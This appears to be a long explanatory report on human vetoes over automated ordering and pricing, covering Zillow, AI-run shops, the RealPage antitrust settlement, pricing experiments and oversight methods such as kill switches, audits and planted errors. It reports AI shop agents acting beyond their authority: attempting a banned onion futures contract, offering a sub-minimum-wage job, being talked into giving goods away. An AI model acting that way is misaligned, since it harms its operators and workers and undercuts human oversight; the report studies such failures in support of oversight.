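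In this account, Zillow Offers never became fully automatic. The company removed the veto from the people who might have lowered a bid, but managers could still raise one. Offer calibration was an upward override, a type that performed worse than downward overrides in the forecasting studies.

Both accounts could be true, because a model that overvalues homes does more harm when managers add to its prices. Separating the two causes would require the model's valuation, the actual bid and the resale price for each home.

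A model that is accurate on average can still lose money because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose three houses are each worth $300,000, and a company offers the model's estimates of $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000. The first owner refuses and the other two accept, so the company pays an average of $310,000. If managers add $10,000 to every offer and the first owner still refuses, the average rises to $320,000. If an expert had instead cut the $320,000 offer to $300,000, the company would have lost nothing.

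Zillow could have afforded that expert. Its revenue goal implies a price of about $333,000 per home, and an hour or two of skilled review would have cost very little next to that. At its peak it bought only about 105 homes a day, though it would have had to review more offers than that because many sellers decline. A supermarket chain that places 100,000 orders a night can't have an expert review each one.

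A working veto would probably have caught many of the bids that were too high for their neighbourhood on the day Zillow made them. It would have been less useful against a later change in the whole market, which local experts might not have foreseen, and pricing experts could not have vetoed the growth target. The experts' earlier record is also mixed, since Zillow lost money on the average home it sold from the start of 2019 to the third quarter of 2020, when they were still adjusting bids.

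The Real Deal reports that specialists at RedfinNow, a Zillow competitor, reviewed the price comparison behind every offer by hand, and that its inspectors visited every home. At Orchard, another competitor, the magazine reports that an automated system handled about 70 percent of valuations and people did the rest, including homes with too few comparable sales nearby. These competitors also had more experience or grew more slowly, so their reviewers may not deserve all the credit. The magazine's anonymous source says Zillow also used pricing specialists to settle some discrepancies, although it had removed most human involvement.

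After the experts, home buyers were the next to judge Zillow's prices, and they didn't buy fast enough. The problem took longer to appear in the accounts. Zillow's average profit per home sold turned positive in late 2020 and stayed positive until the third quarter of 2021, but that average excluded unsold homes. When Zillow realised it was overpaying, it cut spending on renovations. Some contractors then left for competitors, so homes took longer to prepare and sell.

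### Shops run by language models

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have recently begun to run small shops. They choose products and suppliers as well as quantities and prices, so they can go wrong in more ways than a replenishment system. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, set up the experiment.

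The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking costs. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and gave some items away.

Customers, mostly Anthropic employees, noticed some of the shop's errors. One pointed out that the shop charged $3 for a cola that employees could take free from the refrigerator next to it, but the price stayed the same. Another questioned a 25 percent employee discount when nearly all customers were employees. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days. Both customers were right, but they had no veto because the agent could ignore them, and some customers didn't want one because they were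 buying tungsten cheaply.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went better. Newer models ran the shop, the software always displayed what each item had cost, and the agent had to research prices and delivery times before making a quote. The agent also couldn't pay for goods, so every purchase had to involve a person. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Because Anthropic made all these changes over the same period, the results don't show how much the human check on purchases contributed.

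Anthropic also tried a second AI agent as a manager, whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But the manager approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and so had many of the same blind spots. This made the manager a weak substitute for a human veto, much as a planner adds little when their forecast comes from the same sales data as the system's.

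People stopped the two most serious mistakes before they took effect. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee mentioned a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. The shop's agent also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. The veto worked in these cases because someone with the right knowledge happened to be reading the conversation, and most offices have no one who knows the law on onion futures.

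The same project put a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried to trick it. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, they persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

### A café and a boutique in 2026

Andon Labs later opened two real businesses in April 2026. In Stockholm, an agent named Mona, based on Google's Gemini, runs a café where people make the coffee. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff objected, the agent suggested using a high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

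The baristas put the useless purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. One barista told Euronews (2026) that the collection included 10 litres of oil and 9 litres of canned coconut milk. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) also reports 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Andon Labs suspects that the agent can process only a limited amount of text at once and loses access to earlier orders when they fall outside that limit.

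A veto would have stopped the egg order with little effort, since the café places few orders and any barista could have rejected that one in seconds. But nobody asked the staff beforehand, so they saw the mistakes only after delivery. For the gloves, an ordinary stock list would have worked as well as a veto.

Mona's bread orders show the limit of the veto even in a tiny business. On some days Mona ordered too much, which a barista could have corrected, but on others it failed to order in time, and the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. To prevent this, as with the mustard, someone would have had to notice that an order was missing.

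An AI agent named Luna runs Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. Luna began with a $100,000 budget and initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* It chose the shop's concept, stock and prices. Its most visible ordering mistake is in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

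Accounts conflict on how much people control the shop. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by the agent, describes dozens of daily decisions, most made without human input, and a "Board" that the agent consults when it gets stuck. But a reporter from SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that people still have to "rubber stamp" whatever the agent decides. If the reporter is right, a person may have approved the candles, and the shop is a case in which people had a veto and did not use it.

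People took more care over a dismissal. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna recommended firing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The shop's clerks can also veto Luna's instructions informally. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, which Slashdot also quotes, that Luna repeatedly mistook a fixed electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked for it to be removed. The clerk sometimes ignored other instructions too, such as a request to check something in the back when doing so would have left the shop floor unattended.

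Neither business has done well financially. By September, Andon Market had $60,000 left. The café took in about $5,700 in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Daily Sabah notes that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in.

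These results look worse than those of Project Vend's second phase, but a leased shop has to pay rent and attract strangers, and Project Vend's office refrigerator didn't have to do either. A better check on orders would have kept the café from buying some tomatoes it didn't need, but it would not have brought in more customers.

### The failures that become known

These cases are a selected sample, so they can't show how often automatic systems fail or how often people stop them. Zillow had to explain its losses to shareholders because it was a listed company. The AI-run shops exist partly to produce public lessons, and a mistaken order for 120 eggs makes a better story than a week of correct milk orders. Herbrich described the sock problem after Amazon had solved it. A company that loses 2 percent of its sales to empty shelves may never notice, and would have little reason to announce it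 if it did.

When a planner stops an absurd order before the cutoff, the company loses nothing and the press doesn't report it. Publicly known failures therefore also overrepresent cases in which the veto was missing or failed. Someone who read only about Zillow might conclude that pricing experts would have saved the business.

The stock-record study is the exception because it gives an error rate. Rekik and colleagues counted correct records as well as wrong ones, in stores they mostly chose at random, and found that nearly two-thirds of the records were wrong. The study covers a single chain, where no one had reported a failure.

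## Pricing software, automatic acceptance and the legal weight of a right to refuse

A company bears most of the loss from its own ordering mistakes, but its customers pay when its prices are too high. Customers may therefore benefit when a manager rejects a recommended price increase, even if the company earns less. When competitors use the same pricing software, their freedom to reject its recommendations also matters legally, because US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices but lets each company set its own.

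The main example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to apartment landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024, and RealPage has always argued in its defence that landlords can reject the rents it recommends.

### From a recommended rent to the rent on offer

According to the department's complaint, quoted by the law firm Clifford Chance (2024), a property manager using the software chooses every morning whether to accept its recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or override the recommendation.

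Users can leave that choice to a setting called Auto Accept. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) defines it as a feature that, once a user switches it on, applies any recommended price within certain limits, such as a maximum increase or decrease. If the limit is 3 percent a day and yesterday's rent was $2,000, a recommendation of $2,050 takes effect without review, while one of $2,100 waits for the manager. But a rent that rises 1 percent a day also stays within the limit and is about 35 percent higher after 30 days. If the vendor chose the limit and the landlord never changed it, the vendor has in effect decided which increases a person reviews.

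Other settings change the recommended rent before the manager sees it. One guardrail limits how much the recommendation can change from one day to the next. Suppose it can rise by up to 5 percent a day but fall by only 2 percent. If weak demand lowers the rent the model calculates from $2,000 to $1,800, the recommendation takes six days to fall that far. When demand recovers, the recommendation takes three days to return to $2,000.

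The complaint also described a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling", both calculated from competitors' data. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, the complaint alleged that the software never recommended a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling. If the floor is $1,800 and the landlord would do best at $1,700, the manager sees a recommendation of $1,800. The manager can still enter $1,700, but has to work out that figure without the software.

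Finally, a company can require a written explanation for each refusal. If each explanation takes ten minutes, a manager who disagrees with 40 recommendations needs almost seven hours to refuse them all.

### What the government alleged and how RealPage replied

The government alleged that RealPage and landlords unlawfully shared confidential data, that they agreed to use the software in a way that aligned their pricing, and that RealPage monopolised the market for such software. In January 2025 it added six property management companies as defendants.

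None of these claims requires landlords to have promised to charge the recommended rent. Clifford Chance points out that the original complaint did not expressly allege an agreement on price, and that its 87 pages used "recommendations" or a variant more than 125 times. The government argued that landlords aligned how they set rents by adopting software they knew was designed for that purpose. As evidence of this knowledge, it cited their use of a saying about a rising tide lifting all ships.

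The department presents the settlement's terms on automatic acceptance and overrides as a response to allegations in the complaint. According to Multifamily Dive, a separate suit by the attorney general of Washington, D.C., claimed that RealPage policed its contracts and that landlords followed the suggested rents more than 90 percent of the time.

RealPage (2024) replied that its customers "always have 100% discretion to accept or reject" recommendations and "are never punished for declining" them. It also said that users of its two main products accepted fewer than half of the recommendations for new leases. After the 2025 settlement, a lawyer for the company argued that RealPage's past use of confidential data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, 2025).

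The acceptance rates of 90 and 50 percent may differ because they count different things. RealPage's figure excludes renewals. The definition of acceptance also matters, since a rent of $2,190 after a recommendation of $2,200 is a refusal if only exact matches count as acceptances, but an acceptance if any rent within 1 percent counts.

Even a true refusal rate of 50 percent wouldn't show that the software had little influence. Suppose a manager would have kept the rent at $2,000, but the software recommends $2,200. If the manager goes halfway, as people often do with surprising forecasts, the new rent is $2,100. The log records an override, but the tenant pays $100 more because of the recommendation.

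### What RealPage agreed to change

RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, but it agreed to rules for each of the settings that control how a recommended rent becomes the rent charged.

| Part of the software | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Auto Accept | Each user must set the limits individually |
| Limit on daily changes | The same percentage up and down, chosen by the user |
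| Floor and ceiling | Users can let recommendations go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
| Refusing a price | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede it |
| Accepting a price | RealPage may not require it, reward it or give its own staff incentives to obtain it |

The settlement also stops the software, with narrow exceptions, from using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. RealPage can still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases.

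Automatic acceptance remains legal under these terms, as long as the landlord chooses the limit. A landlord could set it at 10 percent and never review another rent. The ban on discouraging overrides applies to RealPage, not to a landlord's own management, and the settlement expressly lets landlords record their override decisions in the software. A large landlord could therefore require its staff to justify every refusal, much as Amazon did with its vendor managers.

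The Justice Department received eight public comments and, according to its notice *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026), kept its position. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the judge's approval in May 2026. *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026) describes the approval as final in its headline and preliminary in its summary, but the Justice Department (2026) treated the judgment as entered in a July filing. So as of December 2026, the terms bind RealPage. They last seven years, though the department can end them after four, and a monitor checks compliance for the first three.

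The judgment neither helps nor hinders private lawsuits against RealPage. The government has also pursued the landlords. The court approved a settlement with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units. Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. On July 6, 2026, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge.

### Court rulings on prices that users can refuse

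The legal weight of a right to refuse depends on what the competitors allegedly agreed to do. Frequent refusals are good evidence against a claim that they agreed to charge the software's prices. But competitors could refuse half the recommendations and still have agreed to pool confidential data.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2*, the guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to license the software and follow its recommendations, and that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had inflated room prices. A federal court in Nevada dismissed both claims, and the guests dropped the first on appeal.

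The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, therefore ruled only on the licences, and in August 2025 it upheld the dismissal. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the court reasoned that plaintiffs must link an agreement to an unreasonable restraint of trade, and that showing competitors separately adopted similar tools isn't enough. Law360 reports that the court declined to rehear the case in December.

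This reasoning seems to depend less on the veto than one might expect. Bloomberg Law's *Hotel-Casinos Win as Ninth Cir. Affirms Collusion Dismissal* (2025) says the guests had not shown a conspiracy just by showing that the hotels delegated pricing decisions to the software. A hotel that accepted every recommendation might win on the same grounds if it had chosen the software independently, and one that often refused could still lose if there were proof of an agreement with its competitors.

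The ruling doesn't settle the question nationally. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) noted that the ruling was then the only federal appeals decision on the subject and that lower courts had disagreed. The law firm identifies three issues that decide these cases: whether competitors agreed to use the same program, how far they rely on it and how much confidential information passes through it. A working veto mainly affects how far competitors rely on the program.

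The Justice Department has taken a stricter view than the Ninth Circuit. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, a similar case about Atlantic City casino hotels, it argued that competing hotels had delegated their pricing to the same provider. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case in September 2024, noting that the software's pricing recommendations did not bind the hotels. The guests who had sued appealed.

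California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, makes it unlawful in itself for anyone who uses or distributes a shared pricing algorithm to coerce others into adopting its recommended price. A vendor that only made refusal tedious could argue that this falls short of coercion. RealPage would find that argument harder to make, because its settlement also forbids discouraging refusal.

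### People who could override a collusive algorithm

The cases assume that people who can refuse a high price may do so. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested this in a laboratory with 300 participants in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*. Each participant played a company with one competitor. In every round, both companies chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers, willing to pay up to 4, bought from the cheaper company or split evenly if the prices were equal. Both companies earned the most if they kept charging 4.

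The algorithm had learned on its own how to keep prices at 4. It charged 4 as long as both companies had done so in the previous round. If one undercut the other, it charged 1 and returned to 4 only after a round in which both had charged 1. Participants practised against it and received figures on its past performance.

A third of the participants set prices without help. Another third could hand all decisions in a game to the algorithm, and the rest could choose to receive its recommendations, which they could override. Everyone played five games of many rounds, with a new random pairing for each game.

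| | Full delegation offered | Recommendations offered |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who chose the algorithm | 53% | 82% |
| Market price in the first game, compared with no algorithm | +0.64 | −0.43 |
| Market price in the last game, compared with no algorithm | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| Profit per company and round when both chose the algorithm | 120 | 69 |

People were more willing to use the algorithm when they could override it, as earlier research on algorithm aversion also found. But they overrode it so often that it failed to keep prices high. In the last game, the average market price was 3.12 without an algorithm and about 2.2 with recommendations. When two participants both delegated fully, the price was always 4.

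Some overrides lowered prices directly, when participants undercut a recommended price of 4. Others kept prices low by accident. Suppose one company undercuts, and the algorithm then recommends 1 to both. The first company follows, but the second finds 1 too low and charges 3. The algorithm recommends 1 again because they haven't both charged it. Participants charged more than a recommended 1 in roughly a third or more of cases, which prolonged these low-price periods. The periods lasted almost two rounds on average, and one lasted 21.

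Full delegation failed for a different reason. Many participants declined it and took advantage of those who accepted. They charged 3 against the algorithm's 4, then 1 while it punished them, and repeated the cycle. This earned them 180 and then 30, an average of 105 a round, while steady cooperation would have earned them 120. Their opponents would have averaged 15. Normann and colleagues found this pattern in 44 of 127 markets with one algorithm and one person, and concluded that these participants cared more about beating their opponent than about their own profit.

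When both companies used the algorithm, the veto cut their profits from 120 to 69, which was bad for them but good for customers. Real pricing managers may behave differently, because they usually answer to someone who wants profit, and they can't always tell within a day whether a competitor is following the same software.

### People who designed the rules themselves

In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) gave people control at an earlier point. The 966 participants acted as online sellers in fixed pairs, competing for one sale per period at prices from 2 to 10. Instead of setting each price, they used a dashboard like those sold to small online merchants. They chose a starting price, a rule to follow after winning a sale and another to follow after losing one. The rules then ran for 50 periods without interruption, and participants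 could revise them before each of the next four games.

All participants could build any strategy the dashboard allowed. The six groups differed only in the advice and shortcuts on the screen.

| What the dashboard added | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.43 |
| A neutral chatbot | 3.52 |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| The warning and a chatbot that favoured cooperation | 4.15 |
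| The warning and a menu of three ready-made strategies | 4.26 |
| The warning and a one-click cooperative strategy | 5.28 |

Every addition except the neutral chatbot raised prices by a statistically significant amount. In the last group, the screen explained that both sellers would earn more if they started at 10 and then matched each other's price, and one click filled in the settings. The average price in this group was 54 percent higher than with the plain dashboard, although only 40 percent of participants adopted this type of strategy, compared with 8 percent on the plain dashboard.

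Part of the price increase came from both sellers seeing the same screen. Hillenbrand and colleagues ran the rules that participants had written for the first game against rules from the plain dashboard. One-click participants' rules still raised the price, but only by 0.63. A vendor that supplies the whole market can therefore expect a larger effect on price than one that supplies a single seller.

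Some sellers may let a language model design even the rules. When two models with extended reasoning designed the rules for both sellers, prices averaged 5.20, about as high as with the one-click option, although nobody had steered the models toward cooperation. An older model without extended reasoning produced lower prices than people did on the plain dashboard.

### When a free choice still raises prices

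People brought prices down in one experiment and let a dashboard push them up in the other, probably because they had control at different points. In the first, they were tempted to undercut in every round. In the second, they decided once and the software carried out their decision 50 times, so a cooperative rule stayed in force throughout. The fixed pairs may also have helped, because sellers who meet again have more reason to cooperate.

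People don't reliably lower prices even when they make every decision. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had 129 participants, in groups of three, choose how much to produce. Total output determined the price, so producing less raised it. Some participants received advice that was secretly 8.25 units too low, the difference between the competitive quantity (24.75 per company) and the quantity that maximised joint profit (16.5). They could ignore the advice, but they kept producing too little and earned more than they would have under competition.

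Such advice can raise prices even if people follow it only partway. If all three companies override the advice by going only halfway, each produces about 20.6 units and the price rises 48 percent, from 25.75 to about 38.1. Each company still gets three-quarters of the extra profit that full compliance would have brought.

Property managers who review every rent each morning resemble the participants in the first experiment. A landlord who sets limits for Auto Accept and then leaves it running resembles those in the second. The direction of overrides also depends on what staff can do and have time to do. Zalando's category managers could only lower the automatic price, whereas the busy hotel managers readily copied large recommended changes.

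A law that protects only the freedom to refuse would allow the one-click dashboard, because nobody rewarded participants for accepting the strategy or made it harder to choose another. RealPage's settlement also governs the limits that shape a recommendation and the data behind it. The data rules may matter more for tenants than the protection of overrides, because they change the recommended price that a manager sees first and that Auto Accept applies without a manager's review.

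## Arrangements that keep the veto effective

RealPage's settlement stops the vendor from discouraging refusals, but property managers also need the time and knowledge to judge which rents to refuse, and their employers have to provide both. For a veto to work, a decision must reach someone in time to stop it, that person must be able to recognise a bad decision and refuse it without penalty, and the refusal must change what the company does. Companies can work toward these conditions in several ways, but most of these help with only one or two.

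### Asking for a forecast instead of an order

A planner who enters a fact or a forecast before the system runs doesn't have to catch each order before the cutoff, and the correction reaches every order that depends on it. In a field study, Kesavan and colleagues found that merchants who could change the forecast raised profit by almost 5 percent.

This arrangement also spares people a calculation they do badly. *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* describes two experiments in which participants placed a single order before a season of uncertain demand. They ordered too few units of high-profit products and too many of low-profit ones. Participants knew how likely each level of demand was, so their mistakes were in choosing how much to order rather than in forecasting.

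Flicker (2025), in *Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms*, proposes a method that leaves this calculation to the system. It is called FIND, short for Forecast to Individualized Normative Distribution, and has three steps:

1. The manager forecasts demand as a single number, drawing on any private information.
2. The system uses past forecasts and what customers then bought to work out how likely each level of demand is, given the new forecast.
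3. The system calculates the order with the highest expected profit.

In a simplified example, a manager forecasts sales of 100 units of a fresh product. The last ten times the manager gave that forecast, demand was 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 110, 120 and 140. If a missed sale costs $4 and a leftover unit costs $1, the best order is large enough to cover demand 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, of the time, which means ordering 110 units. If the costs are reversed, the order should cover demand only 20 percent of the time, which means ordering 70. The manager's forecast is 100 in both cases, and the system also corrects for the manager's habit of forecasting a little too high.

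In eight experiments, FIND outperformed participants' own orders and the algorithms Flicker compared it with. It worked equally well in the last four, where participants received their private information as images, colours and tones instead of numbers. This is promising for buyers who sense that a coat will sell but can't say why.

A company would face problems that an experiment can avoid. A new buyer has no record of past forecasts for the system to learn from. The system can correct for a salesperson who always forecasts 10 percent too low, but if the salesperson notices the correction, they may start to forecast 20 percent too low.

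The company also needs to know whose forecasts are worth asking for. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) describes a test. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 100 for each of 50 products, and no model can predict from the company's data which of them will sell more. If the products for which the planner forecast higher sales do sell more, the planner knows something the model can't learn from those data. The company can then fit a formula that predicts sales from the planner's forecasts within that group, and ignore the planner's forecasts in groups where they don't help predict sales.

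People may be better at judging news than at calculating with it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review, reports that participants in laboratory studies made poor use of numerical information from outside the model, especially when its relation to the outcome was nonlinear. But business students in a 1998 experiment who heard rumours about future movements in a series made good use of the correct ones and quickly recognised the false ones.

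### Choosing cases in which an answer could change the order

A person will still have to check finished orders for some errors. To use that person's time well, a company should select orders that the person might both change and improve. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) shows that a reviewer can know a great deal and still not improve the decision.

Suppose a shop can order one pallet of garden chairs or none, and the system estimates a 60 percent probability of strong demand. A planner who knows about local events would either raise that to 90 percent or lower it to 30 percent, with equal probability. Whether the shop should ask the planner depends on what a surplus costs.

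| | Surplus is cheap | Surplus is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the pallet if demand is strong | $500 | $500 |
| Loss from the pallet if demand is weak | $100 | $500 |
| Expected result of ordering after good news | +$440 | +$400 |
| Expected result of ordering after bad news | +$80 | −$200 |
| Best decision after bad news | Order | Don't order |
| Value of asking the planner | $0 | $100 |

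The planner knows equally much in both cases. When a surplus is cheap, the shop should order the pallet whatever the planner says. When it is expensive, bad news prevents an expected loss of $200, and since bad news comes half the time, asking is worth $100 on average. In general,

value of asking = average over possible answers of (result of the best decision − result of the system's original decision).

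Shah and colleagues call this quantity "boundary regret" and prove that it equals the full value of consulting the person. A supplier's minimum order can make it zero. In an example from Lokad's *Show me the money*, a revised forecast of 55 units is more accurate than the automatic forecast of 50, but the company must place the same order either way, so the revision only adds labour costs.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea with five radiologists and a model that reads chest X-rays. When both kinds of error counted equally, a radiologist's answer tended to matter for the decision in the same cases where it most improved the model's prediction. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed illness, this link disappeared. Among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the radiologist's answer had no estimated value for the decision in 97 percent on average.

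Disagreement is still necessary, because a reviewer who always agrees with the system changes nothing. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a field experiment by Wang and colleagues on loans, in which people and an algorithm did better together than either did alone. The benefit rose when people looked for inconsistencies in the algorithm's output and overrode it because of them. A planner's disagreement is therefore most useful when it comes with a specific reason and the decision about the order is close.

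A company may not need the full calculation. In the X-ray test, the calculation selected better cases than simpler methods did when many cases were close calls. Otherwise, picking the cases closest to the point where the decision changes worked about as well. The car-parts trial also suggests practical criteria. The special issue's introduction lists high margins, short sales histories and large suppliers as signs that merchants' judgement will help. Margin reflects the value at stake, while short sales histories and large suppliers may indicate private information.

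Better selection of cases gives reviewers more time for each one, but it also gives them less practice with ordinary orders and misses errors that planners have never noticed.

### Delaying or splitting large orders

Nobody can refuse an order that leaves the company minutes after the system calculates it, however well the company chose which orders people should review. A delay gives planners time to refuse, and splitting the order also provides evidence. If a chain orders 500 coats now and decides on another 500 in three weeks, even a planner with no private information can see from early sales whether the forecast was right.

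Suppose the second batch costs €2 more per coat because the chain loses a volume discount, or €1,000 in total. If the coats don't sell, cancelling the second batch saves a loss of €15 on each of 500 coats, or €7,500. With *p* as the probability that the coats don't sell, splitting pays when

7,500 × *p* > 1,000 × (1 − *p*),

which is when *p* is above about 12 percent. The true threshold is higher if the second batch might arrive too late or if early sales are misleading.

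The company also has to decide what happens to the second batch if the planner is too busy to act. Releasing the batch automatically unless early sales fall below a set level would give the right result in most cases.

There is little evidence that splitting orders protects the veto. Buch used simulation in *Inventory Models Without Explicit Fixed Ordering Costs* to study how much additional orders reduce risk when a company doesn't know the pattern of seasonal demand. That is the right commercial question, but the simulation covers ordering policies and doesn't test whether people use the extra time to catch errors.

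Only some orders need a delay. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose grading AI agents' actions in banks by how hard they are to undo. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, a trade within a cancellation window is partly reversible, and releasing a payment is irreversible. A retailer could use the same principle to hold a large order of imported coats for two days and send the daily milk order at once.

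### Authority to stop a whole product group

When one error affects thousands of orders, as Amazon's misspelled colours may have, rejecting them one at a time is impractical. A company can instead give a named person the authority to suspend a model, supplier or product group, and make sure that person can be reached before the nightly cutoff.

Hsu and colleagues would require each AI agent in a bank to have a named owner, and their list of possible controls includes a tested kill switch. They also want agents that act without approval to have a tested safe state to fall back on. In replenishment, stopping every order isn't safe because shelves would soon be empty. The fallback could be a simpler rule that the company has already tested, such as refilling to a fixed maximum.

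Stopping the system can be worthwhile even when the person who stops it is probably wrong. If an error would cost a chain €10,000 a day and switching to a simpler ordering rule would cost €2,000 a day in poorer orders, switching is worthwhile when the chance that the error is real exceeds 20 percent. The person with the veto also needs protection from blame for false alarms, and their bonus shouldn't depend on growth or on the share of decisions that are automatic.

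Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a system in which automation stops by default when there is no longer enough evidence to support it. Staff at a payment company check a random sample of the transactions that its software would handle automatically. The company may automate a class of transactions only while these audits show an acceptable error rate. Otherwise, staff go back to handling the whole class.

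If staff check 299 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, the company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent were wrong. But Deng proves that past audits can't establish today's error rate without an assumption about how fast conditions change, so the company adds an allowance for the age of the audit. Suppose it accepts an error rate of up to 1.5 percent and adds 0.1 percentage points for each week since the audit. After four weeks, the estimate is 1.4 percent and automation can continue. After six weeks, it is 1.6 percent and automation stops, even though nobody has found an error.

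Deng tried the method on three sets of financial crime data with simulated audits, assuming that conditions didn't change. In one set, the software could handle 81 percent of transactions, but people still had to review 43 percent because they also audited many of the automatic decisions. Fewer audits would have reduced that work, but permission to automate would have come later. A supermarket would again need a simpler automatic rule as the fallback.

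### Measuring the veto

A company that has set all this up still doesn't know whether its reviewers catch errors. Hsu and colleagues propose checking the approval log for how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. If the log shows that staff approve by reflex, the bank must classify the agent as acting by itself, even if its settings require human approval.

Other researchers propose measures that also count mistaken corrections. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends recording how often reviewers accept machine errors and how often they change output that was right. *When Should Your Team Override AI?* (Atanassova, Khan and Khan, 2026) recommends that teams track their override rate together with override accuracy, the share of overrides that turn out to be correct.

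| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Approval without reading | An expert may be fast, and a screen may sit open over lunch | Proposed as a test of the veto |
| Edit and rejection rates | A veto that nobody uses | A good model also produces low rates | Software often logs them, but nobody has validated thresholds |
| Override accuracy | Harmful overrides | Errors that nobody overrode don't count | Researchers have estimated it after the fact |
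| Planted errors | The share of errors that reviewers recognise | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | Routine at airports, proposed for bank agents |
| Random audits of automatic decisions | Errors that no exception rule flagged | Old audits may no longer apply | Simulated with fraud data |
| Ignoring a random share of overrides | What overrides earn | Rare failures may not occur during the test | Tried with car parts and clothes |

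A company can come closest to measuring the catch rate directly by planting errors. It inserts wrong orders among the real ones, records whether reviewers stop them, and blocks any that get through before they reach a supplier. Inserting them just before review tests only whether people recognise errors, while inserting them before the exception rules run also shows how many the rules flag and how many flagged orders staff have time to review.

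Airports have long used this method. Many add images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of these images. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

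That score may overstate screeners' skill. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third to be flawed or unrealistic. The flaws included a gun lying in plain view on a small purse and objects that seemed to pass through a shoe. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

Planted errors may also help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 percent of the ordinary screens contained a T, and people tend to miss rare targets. Adding 50 screens with a T to 250 ordinary ones helped students find more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the added screens. A company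 that plants only misplaced decimal points may therefore train its planners to find those errors but do little to help them notice a cancelled promotion.

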